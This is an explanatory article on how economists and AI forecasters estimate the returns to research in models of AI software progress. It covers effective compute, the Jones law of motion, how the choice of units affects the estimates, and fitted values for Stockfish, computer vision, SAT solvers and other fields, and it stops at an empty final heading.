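# Returns to investment in models of AI progress, and why estimates fall near one

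## Growth from more computing power and from better use of it

In growth models of artificial intelligence, the returns to investment measure how much the technology improves when more research goes into it. Economists developed the idea to study whole economies and particular products, such as computer chips and seed corn. AI forecasters have since borrowed it because returns affect what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. Progress would speed up with each round of improvement if returns were above one, and slow down if they were below it. Published estimates for software are rough, and many are close to one.

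In these models, research usually improves the efficiency with which AI systems turn calculation into performance. Progress also comes, more visibly, from developers using more compute, which is the quantity of calculation that goes into training, testing or running a system. Compute has grown because chips got better and companies bought far more of them, while efficiency has grown because researchers found better network designs, training methods and data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual measure of algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. An algorithm that reaches the same benchmark result as another with half the compute is therefore twice as good. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, since better training data also counts towards it.

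Gains from more compute and from more efficient methods multiply. Suppose a developer trains a new model on 4 times the compute of its predecessor, using methods that are 3 times as efficient. To match the new model with the old methods, the developer would have needed 4 × 3 = 12 times the original compute. Researchers call the product of physical compute and efficiency effective compute, which has grown twelvefold in this example. How much this increase improves capability depends on the task and how it is scored, so the new model is not necessarily twelve times as capable.

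Hernandez and Brown made early use of the idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They estimated that image-recognition models became 25 times more efficient between 2012 and 2018. Combining this with the growth in compute, they estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments rose 7.5-million-fold over the same period, with a factor of about 300,000 coming from better hardware and more spending on it. They were unsure how well the factor of 25 represented AI in general. For language models from 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated a factor of about 22,000 from efficiency and about a million from compute, which multiply to about 22 billion. They calculated the efficiency factor by extending an estimated trend over the nine years, and did not observe a gain of that size directly in their data.

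*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists several reservations about measuring progress with a single number, effective compute, including that progress may be faster at reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities than at reaching new ones, and that some improvements save more compute at large scales than at small ones. The dependence on scale is the more serious problem, because the multiplication above is valid only if the factor of 3 would be the same had the developer trained with a hundredth of the compute. *GATE* still uses effective compute, on the grounds that it is a good enough abstraction and that major AI companies use it in their own planning.

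### Growth rates, doublings and elasticities

Percentages are awkward for comparing factors that multiply. In the invented example, compute rose by 300% and efficiency by 200%, but effective compute rose by 1,100%. Logarithms are easier to use because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Measured in doublings (logarithms to base 2), compute doubled twice, efficiency about 1.58 times and effective compute about 3.58 times. Economists often prefer log points, which are 100 times the natural logarithm of the growth factor. Compute rose by 138.6 log points, efficiency by 109.9 and effective compute by 248.5. A doubling is 69.3 log points, and for small changes log points and percentages are nearly equal.

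Counting growth in doublings makes it possible to divide progress between compute and efficiency. In the example, compute supplied 56% of the growth and efficiency 44%. Ho and colleagues report a million-fold growth in compute, which is about 20 doublings, and a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, which is about 14. Compute therefore accounts for about 58% of the total, which they describe as "slightly under two-thirds".

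Rates of growth follow the same rule. A proportional growth rate is the change in a quantity over a short time, divided by the quantity itself. Write E for effective compute, A for efficiency and C for compute, so that E = A × C. The product rule of calculus then gives

g_E = g_A + g_C,

where g is the growth rate of each. Small numbers show why. If compute grows by 2% and efficiency by 3%, the product is 1.02 × 1.03 = 1.0506, a rise of 5.06%, and the stray 0.06 shrinks to nothing as the time step gets shorter. Doubling times, being inversely related to growth rates, combine through their reciprocals. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency doubled about every eight months, and they take from earlier work the finding that compute doubled about every six. Effective compute would then have doubled every 3.4 months or so.

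An elasticity is the percentage change in output that comes from a 1% increase in an input. If the elasticity stays constant at k, doubling the input multiplies the output by 2 to the power k. The output therefore doubles when k is 1, quadruples when k is 2, and rises by about 41% when k is 0.5. Elasticities have no units, so we can compare one for chess programs with one for crop yields.

### Efficiency as what is left over

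Researchers can count compute, at least in principle, but they mostly have to infer efficiency from what compute does not explain. The method comes from growth accounting, which Robert Solow applied to the American economy in 1957. It subtracts the growth of each input, weighted by its elasticity, from the growth of output. The remainder is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). In an imaginary economy, output grows by 3% a year, capital by 4% and labour by 1%. With the customary weights of 0.3 for capital and 0.7 for labour, the inputs explain 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9 percentage points of output growth. The remaining 1.1 points are TFP growth.

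Economists can't observe TFP directly, and their estimates of it change when they measure the inputs differently. Romer (1990) recalls in *Endogenous Technological Change* that economists in the 1950s attributed almost all the growth in output per hour to technology; later researchers attributed more of it to a better workforce and more capital. Economists also have to infer the weights on the inputs. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) write in *Estimating Idea Production* that the standard practice is to use the share of national income that goes to wages as the elasticity of labour and assign the rest to capital. This can go wrong if the accounts miss an input, such as land, or if some firms have a lot of market power.

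AI efficiency usually comes out of the same kind of subtraction. Ho and colleagues began with a scaling law, an empirical formula by which a language model's prediction error falls as its number of parameters N (its adjustable internal values) and its quantity of training data D increase. They then replaced N and D with effective quantities that rise exponentially with the year of publication Y, as in

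D_eff = D × exp[g × (Y − Y₀)],

where Y₀ is a reference year, and fitted the formula to data on more than 200 models. When newer models predict text better than their size and data would suggest, the fit credits the difference to g. The scaling law does the job here that factor shares do in Solow's accounts, and the calendar picks up the remainder.

That remainder also includes whatever the accounts leave out. An essay on software progress in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives the example of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. One such model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train. Analysts do not normally count the larger model's compute as part of the smaller one's, so nearly all of the saving is recorded as efficiency. Developers also adopted better methods and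 used more compute in the same years, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge makes the two contributions hard to separate statistically.

Experiments can avoid some of these problems. Ho and colleagues describe one from outside AI, by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, which used programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. They ran 2019 versions of the programs on machines from 1999, and versions from the early 2000s on machines from 2019. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, so two decades of better software had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware. A comparable test for today's largest language models would mean retraining them with the methods of ten years ago, which would be enormously expensive.

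An error in the remainder, the growth left for ideas to explain, carries over into the estimated returns to research. As Erdil and colleagues note, if the remainder is smaller, the same research effort appears to have produced less, and the estimated returns fall.

### Research as the source of efficiency

Solow's model included a growth rate for productivity but did not explain it. According to *Paul Romer* (Jones, 2019), a review of the work that won Romer a Nobel prize, the conventional view when Romer began work in the early 1980s was that nothing else in the economy could influence productivity growth. Romer put research inside the model. Firms pay for research in the hope of profit, and it produces designs, which are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use a design at once without using it up.

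His example was a disk drive. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, and with one factory and 100 workers it then makes 2 trillion megabytes of storage a year. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the output without further design work. If the firm had spent 20,000 hours designing a 30-megabyte drive instead, the two factories would have made 6 trillion megabytes, three times the original output from twice the inputs. A better training method for AI is nonrival in the same way, because once somebody has found it, it can save compute on every later training run.

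Jones (1998), in *Growth*, reduces this family of models to one relation, in which the growth rate of productivity is proportional to the number of researchers. Doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate. He had already objected in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that industrial economies do not behave like this, since research effort grew enormously during the twentieth century and growth rates did not. In his modified version, past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find. Unless they help at least as much as Romer's model assumes, a steady growth rate requires a number of researchers that keeps growing. His equation for this is now the standard tool for estimating returns to research, including in AI.

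In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define research productivity as a growth rate divided by the number of researchers behind it. The density of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but by the time they wrote, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy, they find that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, since 23 times the effort with steady growth would cut growth per researcher to a twenty-third. Slower growth in total factor productivity accounts for the remaining factor of less than two.

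"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses "idea" in a narrow sense, to mean a fixed proportional improvement, say 1%. An engineer who adds far more transistors to a chip than a predecessor did in 1971 can therefore still count as less productive. Bloom and colleagues suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title.

Economy-wide figures count against the idea that new products make up for older ones running out of improvements. But aggregate research productivity can appear to fall even when productivity within each product is constant, if researchers spread themselves over more and more products. So Bloom and colleagues also studied chips, crops, medical treatments and individual firms. They found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for seed yields, and fell in more than 85% of the firms in their sample.

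Returns to research can be large even if ideas are getting harder to find. If every doubling of research doubled efficiency, a constant research effort would still bring slower and slower proportional gains. The usual measure of how fast the difficulty grows is r, the number of doublings of efficiency that come with each doubling of research. For American TFP, r is about a third. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives a central estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, the software with the best records, and median estimates above one for four other kinds of software. In a post titled *Efficiency and resource use scaling parity*, Ege Erdil observes that the returns to efficiency research tend to be of order one across quite different fields, and that "we have no good a priori reason to expect this". The accounting would also allow an r of a tenth or ten,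 so it doesn't explain why so many estimates are near one.

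## What the returns parameter measures

Estimates of r rest on an equation that Jones devised in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Erdil and colleagues call it the Jones law of motion, a law of motion being a rule for how fast something changes given where it is now. For a factor F that research improves, such as algorithmic efficiency, the law is

(1/F) × dF/dt = θ × F^(−β) × I^λ.

The left side is the proportional growth rate of F, the level reached so far. On the right, I is research input, and θ, β and λ are constants.

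The constant θ sets the overall speed, and its value depends on the choice of units. If an analyst switches to counting researchers in thousands, or time in months, θ changes but the two exponents stay the same.

The exponent λ measures how much the growth rate rises when more research is done at the same time. Doubling the growth rate takes twice as many researchers when λ is 1 and four times as many when λ is 0.5. Economists attribute values below 1 to "stepping on toes", where researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. A meta-analysis that Erdil and colleagues cite found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

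The exponent β describes how quickly further proportional improvement gets harder as F rises. When β is 1, each doubling of F halves the growth rate a fixed team can achieve. When β is 0, past progress doesn't affect the growth rate, so a fixed team can sustain steady growth forever, as Romer's model assumes. If β were negative, past discoveries would help so much that growth would speed up even with a fixed team.

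The law holds λ and β constant, but if efficiency has a ceiling, they can't stay constant near it. *GATE* therefore multiplies the growth rate by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks to 0 as efficiency approaches an assumed maximum. Without such a correction, r applies only to research that is still far from any limit.

### Two ways to derive r

The shorter derivation assumes a steady path, on which F and I each grow at a constant rate. Take logarithms of both sides of the law and differentiate with respect to time. The growth rate of F is constant, so the left side becomes zero, leaving

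0 = λ × g_I − β × g_F, and so g_F = (λ/β) × g_I.

The returns parameter r is the ratio λ/β. More research raises the growth rate, rising difficulty lowers it, and growth is steady when the two effects cancel. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, research input that grows by 10% a year sustains efficiency growth of about 20% a year. As long as β is positive, F tends to return to this path. If F grows too fast, difficulty outpaces research and growth slows, and the reverse happens if F grows too slowly. Jones concluded from this that long-run growth depends on population growth, since the number of researchers cannot outgrow the population indefinitely.

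Dividing the growth rate of F by the growth rate of research input gives r only on or near the steady path. If a field held its research input flat, F would still grow slowly, so the ratio would be infinite whatever the true value of r.

The second derivation does not need constant growth at the start. Multiplying the law by F^β gives

F^(β−1) × dF/dt = θ × I^λ.

The left side is the rate of change of F^β, divided by β. Adding up both sides over time gives the integrated form,

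F(t)^β = F(0)^β + β × θ × ∫ I^λ dt.

F^β rises in proportion to the running total of I^λ, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes as cumulative research net of duplication. If research input I grows at a constant rate, I^λ grows at λ times that rate, and so does its running total once the early years have become negligible. F^β is then proportional to I^λ, so F is proportional to I^(λ/β), or I^r. Each doubling of research input therefore goes with r doublings of F.

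Many writers define r by doublings of *cumulative* research. On a steady path this is equivalent, because current and cumulative research grow at the same rate. On other paths the definitions can differ. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so that r is 1, and a laboratory keeps its staff constant. It can double its cumulative research by doubling the total time it has worked. The extra time adds no duplication, so accumulated I^λ doubles too, and F roughly quadruples (ignoring its starting level). If the laboratory had doubled its cumulative research by growing at a steady rate, F would only have doubled.

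### What different values imply

Suppose research input rises tenfold along a steady path, which is 3.32 doublings, and that this takes ten years.

| r | Rise in efficiency | Doublings of efficiency | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 1.66 | 6.0 years |
| 1 | 10-fold | 3.32 | 3.0 years |
| 2 | 100-fold | 6.64 | 1.5 years |

Efficiency grows steadily in all three cases, so an r of 2 does not make progress accelerate when the research comes from a steadily growing human workforce. Growth per researcher also falls tenfold in every row, so we cannot infer r from a fall in research productivity like the one Bloom and colleagues documented unless we also know how fast the output was growing.

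Two fields with the same r can respond to extra research at very different speeds. If r is 1 and a field's research is doubling every three years, a sudden doubling of staff on top of that growth will eventually make efficiency twice what it would have been. When λ and β are both 1, the growth rate of efficiency doubles immediately, and the field gets halfway to the extra gain in three years. When both are 0.3, the growth rate rises by only 23% at first, and getting halfway takes about twelve years. So r is a poor guide to what a sudden expansion will achieve in its first year or two.

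### Why accumulated spending has returns of one

Some things grow simply because people keep buying more of them. If each unit of spending adds the same amount to a stock, then

dF/dt = θ × I.

Dividing by F puts this in the form of the Jones law, with λ = 1 and β = 1, so r = 1. Doubling spending along a steady path eventually doubles the stock. The proportional growth from a fixed budget declines only because the budget adds the same purchases to a larger stock.

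Computing hardware is the main example for AI. *GATE* builds up the world's stock of compute from yearly purchases and assumes that about 30% of it wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Purchases and stock still double together when growth is steady. If chip performance per dollar is fixed and purchases grow at a continuous rate of 40% a year, the stock settles at 1/(0.4 + 0.3), or about 1.4, times current annual purchases. *GATE* also makes rapid expansion more expensive, to represent bottlenecks such as the time it takes to build a chip factory. But this added cost depends on the ratio of new purchases to existing stock, which is also constant when growth is steady.

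If chip performance per dollar keeps improving, the stock grows faster than spending and its apparent r rises above 1. Analysts can avoid this by treating hardware improvement as a separate factor driven by its own research.

The returns also change if output depends on the stock raised to a power. Capital with a weight of 0.3 in national output accumulates with r = 1, but it contributes the stock to the power 0.3. Doubling investment eventually doubles the stock, which raises the contribution by 0.3 doublings, so r for the contribution is 0.3.

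### Quantities that look like r

The exponent λ is the easiest to mistake for r, because both describe how much progress more research produces. In a field with λ = 1 and β = 2, doubling the number of researchers immediately doubles the growth rate, but r is only 0.5. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the immediate response is weaker, but r is 2.

Another candidate is 1 − β. Multiplying the Jones law by F gives

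dF/dt = θ × F^(1−β) × I^λ,

which is how Tadepalli writes it. Here 1 − β is the elasticity of absolute improvement with respect to the level already reached. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say that this elasticity is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. That is compatible with any positive r. The elasticity reaches 1 when β is 0, and at that point r is infinite. If λ is 1 and r is 1, the elasticity is 0.

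A financial rate of return is a percentage per year on money, whereas r has no time unit and does not include prices. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on research and $10 billion on compute. If r is 0.3, a permanent 10% increase in its research budget eventually makes its methods about 3% more efficient, which saves about $280 million a year for an extra $100 million a year of research. A second company with the same research budget, an r of 2 and a compute bill of only $100 million would save about $17 million a year from the same increase. If saving compute is the only benefit, the extra research is worth its cost for the first company but not for the second, even though the second has a higher r.

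Finally, a scaling-law exponent describes how a model's performance responds to compute, with no research involved. Cunningham and colleagues treat the effect of research on efficiency and the effect of efficiency on capability as separate steps. A low r means that research raises efficiency only weakly, but performance may still respond strongly to the efficiency gained.

### One equation in several notations

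The literature writes the Jones law with different letters, and some letters change meaning from one work to the next.

| Work | Level | Research input | λ | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | A | L_A | λ | 1 − φ | λ/(1 − φ) |
| Bloom and colleagues | A | S | 1 | 0 if α is constant; β if α falls as A^(−β) | 1/β |
| Erdil and colleagues, at Epoch AI | A | I | λ | β | λ/β |
| *GATE*, for software | S | I_S^RD | λ_S | φ_S | λ_S/φ_S |
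| Cunningham and colleagues | A | R | ε_(Ȧ,R) | 1 − ε_(Ȧ,A) | ε_(Ȧ,R)/(1 − ε_(Ȧ,A)) |

The dot in Ȧ means a rate of change, and Cunningham and colleagues' ε is the elasticity of its first subscript with respect to its second. The symbol easiest to misread is φ, which is 1 − β in Jones's notation and β in *GATE*. S is research input for Bloom and colleagues but software efficiency in *GATE*. Bloom and colleagues use α for research productivity.

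### The choice of unit for progress

A number like r looks as though it should be free of units, since it is a ratio of growth rates. It does survive a change of scale. Measuring efficiency relative to 2020 or to 2012 makes no difference, because multiplying F by a constant leaves its growth rate alone. A change of power is another matter. Suppose somebody measures progress by F^k. This grows k times as fast as F, from the same research, so

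r for F^k = k × (r for F).

In the law of motion, β becomes β/k and λ stays the same.

The value of r depends on how progress is measured. Engineers can measure progress in chips, for example, by how narrow transistors are or by how many fit on a square millimetre. Both measures are valid, but halving the width quadruples the density, so r for density is twice r for narrowness. In AI, training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the quantity of training data. If developers increase both in proportion, a fourfold gain in efficiency lets them train a model twice as large on the same budget. The estimate of r would therefore be half as large if progress were measured by the largest affordable model rather than by compute saved.

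Erdil and colleagues offer a rule for choosing F: the law is appropriate if exponentially growing research should eventually lead to exponential growth in F. They use it to decide between a measure X, its logarithm and its exponential. In chess, for example, a gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so the rating behaves like a logarithm. If the rating rises by a steady number of points a year, its proportional growth rate keeps falling, and using it as F would make the returns seem to dwindle. The exponential 10^(Elo/400) would grow exponentially, as the rule requires. But so would its square, 10^(Elo/200), which has twice the r. Because every power of an exponentially growing quantity also grows exponentially, the rule doesn't determine which exponential to use.

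Bloom and colleagues count a fixed proportional improvement as one idea, which is a convention too. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short online comment on their work, asks why this should be the benchmark. The objection is fair when applied to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, because that depends on the unit. Suppose each researcher adds one bushel per acre to crop yields every year, however high yields already are. Ideas are no harder to find than before if an idea is an extra bushel, but they are harder to find if an idea is a 1% improvement. Yet r for yields is 1 under both definitions, because it compares the growth of yields with the growth of research, without counting ideas.

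Using r requires a reason to prefer F to its square. For AI, the best reason is that efficiency multiplies compute, at least when the gain does not depend on scale, and this fixes k at 1. *GATE* accordingly measures software efficiency in effective FLOP per FLOP, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. This unit makes it sensible to compare r for software with the r of 1 for accumulated hardware. It also makes 1 a meaningful threshold for AI that does research, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

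The unit doesn't specify which compute the methods save. Cunningham and colleagues define efficiency by the compute needed to train a model to a given level. Tadepalli mainly uses the compute needed to run a trained model, arguing that this determines how much AI labour a fixed stock of chips can supply. The two can improve at different rates, and each can improve more on some tasks than on others. Erdil and colleagues warn that a narrow benchmark can come to require much less compute to pass while a broader one shows less progress.

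### The choice of unit for research

The same problem arises in the denominator, where a measure of research that grows twice as fast as another gives half the r. Over six years, an imaginary laboratory quadruples its staff, and wages double. Its experiments grow to use 64 times as much compute, while the price per unit of compute falls to an eighth of its original level. The research budget is split equally between staff and compute throughout, and efficiency rises 16-fold, or four doublings.

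| Measure of research input | Growth | Doublings | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4-fold | 2 | 2.0 |
| Spending in dollars | 8-fold | 3 | 1.33 |
| Staff and compute, weighted by spending | 16-fold | 4 | 1.0 |
| Experimental compute | 64-fold | 6 | 0.67 |

Estimates of r from the same history fall both above and below 1, depending on which inputs are counted. Counting only staff gives a high r because this attributes to researchers all the progress that extra experiments made possible. Counting only compute gives a low r because compute grew faster than the other inputs over this period.

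Cunningham and colleagues recommend weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending. They justify the weights by assuming that the laboratory minimizes its costs, so it spends on each input until an extra dollar buys the same amount of research from any of them. Each input's share of spending then equals its elasticity. If the laboratory misjudges what its inputs are worth, the shares will reflect the mistake. The alternative is to divide total spending by a price index for research. In the example, wages double once and compute prices halve three times, so the index halves once, and three doublings of spending become four doublings of real input. Both methods give the same result. They are harder to apply to real laboratories, because Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on how much laboratories spend running AI models for research, and no ready-made price index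 that combines rising wages with falling compute prices.

Bloom and colleagues divided American research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers to get the number of such workers the money could have hired. For the imaginary laboratory, this method gives two doublings of input and an r of 2, the same as using headcount. It corrects for rising pay but not for the falling price of compute, an omission that has little effect for most of the twentieth century but a large one for AI.

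Headcount also overstates the growth in research input when a field expands by hiring less productive people. If the laboratory's average researcher became 20% less productive as the staff grew, its quality-adjusted staff would have risen 3.2-fold instead of 4-fold, and r by that measure would be about 2.4. Erdil and colleagues note that dividing by wages may not fully correct for this.

The estimate of r also depends on whose research is counted. For a chess program, the relevant input could be the few people working on the best programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. Narrow groups often grow much faster because they start from almost nothing, so counting only them gives a lower r. Analysts could in principle choose the measure of input that best explains progress, but Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure explains it significantly better than assuming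 that research has no effect. The choice therefore usually depends on the analyst's prior judgement.

### Capability as a hard case

Efficiency has a natural unit because it is measured in terms of compute, but most people who ask how fast AI is improving are asking about general capability, which has no such unit.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. To get a quantity that grows exponentially, they take e^ECI. They put the elasticity of this quantity with respect to training compute at about 6.5, so doubling compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. If efficiency raises capability in the same way as compute, an r of 1 for efficiency becomes an r of 6.5 for capability. But the size of a point is a convention. If Epoch AI had made each point ten times as large, the gap between any two models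 would be a tenth as many points, and r would be 0.65. The choice of scale can therefore put r above or below 1, even if the index's designers didn't intend it to.

The analysis can still work if the arbitrary exponent cancels later. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the response of capability to efficiency by the response of research effort to capability. Stretching the capability index raises the first number and lowers the second by the same factor, so their product doesn't change. The difficulty is then in estimating the second number, which requires finding out how much a higher score increases research effort.

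Tadepalli instead converts capability into research output, observing that the underlying level of AI technology "has no natural units". He starts with the time horizon, which METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, measures as the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model completes half the time. Horizons have been growing by 1.93 log units a year on his preferred trend, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software. Dividing the growth from software by 0.86, his figure for research growth, gives an r of about 1.03 for the horizon.

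He then assumes a distribution of research tasks by length under which the share of work that only humans can do is inversely proportional to the horizon raised to the power 1.31. Measured by how fast that share shrinks, r is about 1.35. Finally, he calculates how much research could be done if AI labour were unlimited and only the human share limited it. This ceiling rises faster than the human share shrinks, by a factor that depends on how easily one research task can substitute for another. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about substitution, the factor is about 2.6 and r is 3.45. From the same growth in research, he gets an r of 1.07 for efficiency.

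All three capability figures describe the same progress, and each measure is a power of the others. The ceiling is the most suitable measure for comparing r with 1, because it is in the same unit as the research input. Its drawback is that r then depends on the exchange rate, the last factor, which runs from 1 to almost 6 across the range that Tadepalli allows for substitution between tasks. With everything else unchanged, that would put r for the ceiling anywhere from about 1.4 to 8.

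## Estimates fitted to the history of software

Analysts can use measures of efficiency and research to find the values of θ, λ and β that best reproduce a field's history. Erdil and colleagues made the first systematic estimates of this kind for software in 2024. The integrated form of the Jones law gives one equation for any two dates. Solving for three unknowns takes three equations, and therefore measurements of efficiency at four dates. Allowing for even the simplest kind of random error takes a fourth equation. Few fields of software have records that good, and most have only a single figure for average progress over ten or twenty years.

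### Four ways to fit the equation

The quickest method, which Erdil and colleagues call the naive method, is to divide the average growth rate of efficiency by that of research. It is exact on a steady path. Off that path, it still works well if research has kept rising and λ is large, because the running total of I^λ then comes almost entirely from recent research. When λ is small, a year with little research adds nearly as much to the total as a year with a lot, and the method can be badly wrong.

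Linear regression uses more of the history. Taking logarithms of the Jones law gives

log(growth rate of F) = log θ − β × log F + λ × log I,

which any statistics program can fit. But the method breaks down if efficiency ever stalls or falls, because zero and negative growth rates have no logarithm. American productivity, for example, fell between 1976 and 1983. Measuring growth over longer intervals can get round this, but research input then varies more within each interval, which makes the approximation worse.

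Maximum likelihood estimation uses a model of research progress that includes randomness. F^β drifts upwards at a pace proportional to I^λ, with random shocks around the drift, so a day of heavy research counts as several days of light research. The analyst then searches for the parameters that make the observed history most probable. Erdil and colleagues consider this the best method when data are plentiful and the model of the shocks is right, but there is little theoretical basis for choosing that model. Two of the versions they consider differ only in whether all research done at the same moment is subject to the same shock, yet they give substantially different estimates of λ, β and r.

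In Bayesian inference, the analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters, and shifts weight towards the values that best explain the observations. This works even with fewer observations than parameters, but the answer then depends heavily on the prior.

### Why the ratio is easier to estimate than its parts

If research grows by 10% a year and efficiency by 20%, a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.3 fit the data, but so do a λ of 1 and a β of 0.5. With a suitable θ for each, both pairs predict exactly the same history, and more years of the same growth would not distinguish them. The data show only that λ is twice β, so r is 2.

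Statisticians call this problem multicollinearity. Real histories are never perfectly steady, so they contain some information about the separate exponents, but often very little. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the effective number of observations for telling λ and β apart is the actual number times 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between log F and log I. The series that Bloom and colleagues used for American productivity has 67 yearly observations and a correlation of 0.974, which leaves about three. The maximum likelihood estimates are therefore imprecise, with a λ of 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and a β of 5.42 (standard error 2.51).

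One weakness of the ratio is that the law also predicts steady growth if λ and β are both zero. In that case, efficiency grows at a fixed rate however much research anyone does, and r is zero divided by zero. A steady history therefore determines r only if we assume that research affects growth. For American productivity, Erdil and colleagues could not reject a λ of zero (p = 0.13). When they refitted the model 100 times to resampled data, six of the fits had a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. The standard error of r was 17.4 with those six fits included. Without them, it was 0.056, around an estimate of 0.25.

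Separating λ from β requires data from a period when research departed from its trend. If efficiency growth jumps as soon as research does, λ is large, and if growth then fades as efficiency rises, β is also large.

### The chess engine Stockfish

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has unusually good records of its development. Whenever developers add an improvement, the project estimates how many Elo points the program has gained. It also publishes a rule for how many points the program gains from extra computing time. Erdil and colleagues combined the two and defined the efficiency gain from a rise of ΔE points as exp(ΔE/142.987). By this formula, a version 99 points stronger than its predecessor counts as twice as efficient.

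The Stockfish estimate measures research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, where developers try out proposed changes. The data include daily figures for research and 255 measurements of efficiency, covering about a decade from 2013. Efficiency jumped in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. Such a jump would be almost impossible if shocks followed a normal distribution, so the model uses a family of distributions that allows rare, large upward moves.

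The best fit has a λ of 0.392 (standard error 0.079) and a β of 0.476 (0.066). Doubling the number of tests therefore raises the growth rate of efficiency by about 31%, while each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate that a given amount of testing produces by about 28%. The ratio of λ to β, r, is 0.825 (standard error 0.15), usually rounded to 0.83. That is a little over one standard error below 1, so the data do not rule out returns above 1.

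The evidence that research matters at all is stronger here than for American productivity. Erdil and colleagues could reject a λ of zero (p = 0.004). They also fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and checked how well it predicted the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable with λ free as with λ fixed at zero, which they regard as only a slight advantage. They chose the 80% cut-off so that the jump of 2020 would fall in the first part.

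Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55% a year by its testing growth of 23% gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.825. For American productivity, the same shortcut gives 0.27, close to the fitted 0.25. With an r of 0.825, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%. The fitted equation therefore implies that much of Stockfish's progress came from starting well below its steady path, where improvements were still easy to find.

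One possible source of bias in the estimate of 0.83 is that the amount of testing may itself depend on progress. If developers run more tests when they have promising ideas, tests and progress will rise together even if the tests contribute little. If they test more when improvements are hard to find, the data will understate the effect of testing. Erdil and colleagues say the error could go either way. The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that changes the amount of research but has no other effect on progress. A gift of computers made for reasons unrelated to chess might qualify. Erdil and colleagues did not find a suitable instrument.

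The count of tests also leaves out developers' time, as well as ideas from other fields, including the neural-network research behind the 2020 jump. The true r is higher if these inputs grew more slowly than testing, and lower if they grew faster.

The estimate also depends on the conversion from Elo points to doublings of computing time, and a modest error there could move r from below 1 to above it. If a doubling were worth 80 points instead of 99, every measured gain in efficiency would equal 24% more doublings, and r would be 1.02.

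### Four fields with one observation each

Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress for four other kinds of software: computer vision; reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error; solvers for logical satisfiability (SAT) problems; and linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under constraints. They measured research input by counting the different people who had published papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work. They then used Bayesian inference with a single observation for each field.

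In the prior, λ and β were independent and positive, each with a median of 1 and a very long tail. This implies a prior for r with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5, which a single observation narrowed considerably.

| Field | Measured progress | Subject of the papers whose authors were counted | r from dividing growth rates | Fitted r (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
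| Computer vision | Efficiency of training doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 | Computer vision and deep learning | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Efficiency in the use of training samples doubled every 11 months, 2015–2019 | Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Efficiency doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 | Boolean satisfiability | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
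| Linear programming | Efficiency rose ninefold, 1998–2018 | Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four fitted values lie between 1 and the result of simple division. The prior may explain part of this, since its median is 1. The pull toward 1 is strongest for linear programming. Erdil and colleagues warn that the results are sensitive to the prior, especially its assumption about the initial pace of progress. With one observation, they also could not test whether the Jones law describes these fields.

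The estimate for SAT solvers deserves the least weight, even though its interval is the only one entirely above 1. It assumes that the solvers' algorithms doubled in efficiency every two years, a rate that nobody measured. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from the traditional two-year doubling of hardware efficiency and the conclusion of Fichte, Hecher and Szeider that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. Judging by the table, the number of authors rose by about 8% a year for SAT solvers and 7% for linear programming, so nearly all of the difference between their estimates, 4.17 and 1.51, comes from the figures for progress.

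Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess because it has the best data, and calls the chess estimate weak evidence against runaway progress in AI software. It also notes that the data from these fields measure different kinds of efficiency. The threshold of 1 applies most directly to the efficiency of running a program, but the computer vision data concern training, and the reinforcement learning data concern the number of samples a program learns from.

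### Later estimates that include language models

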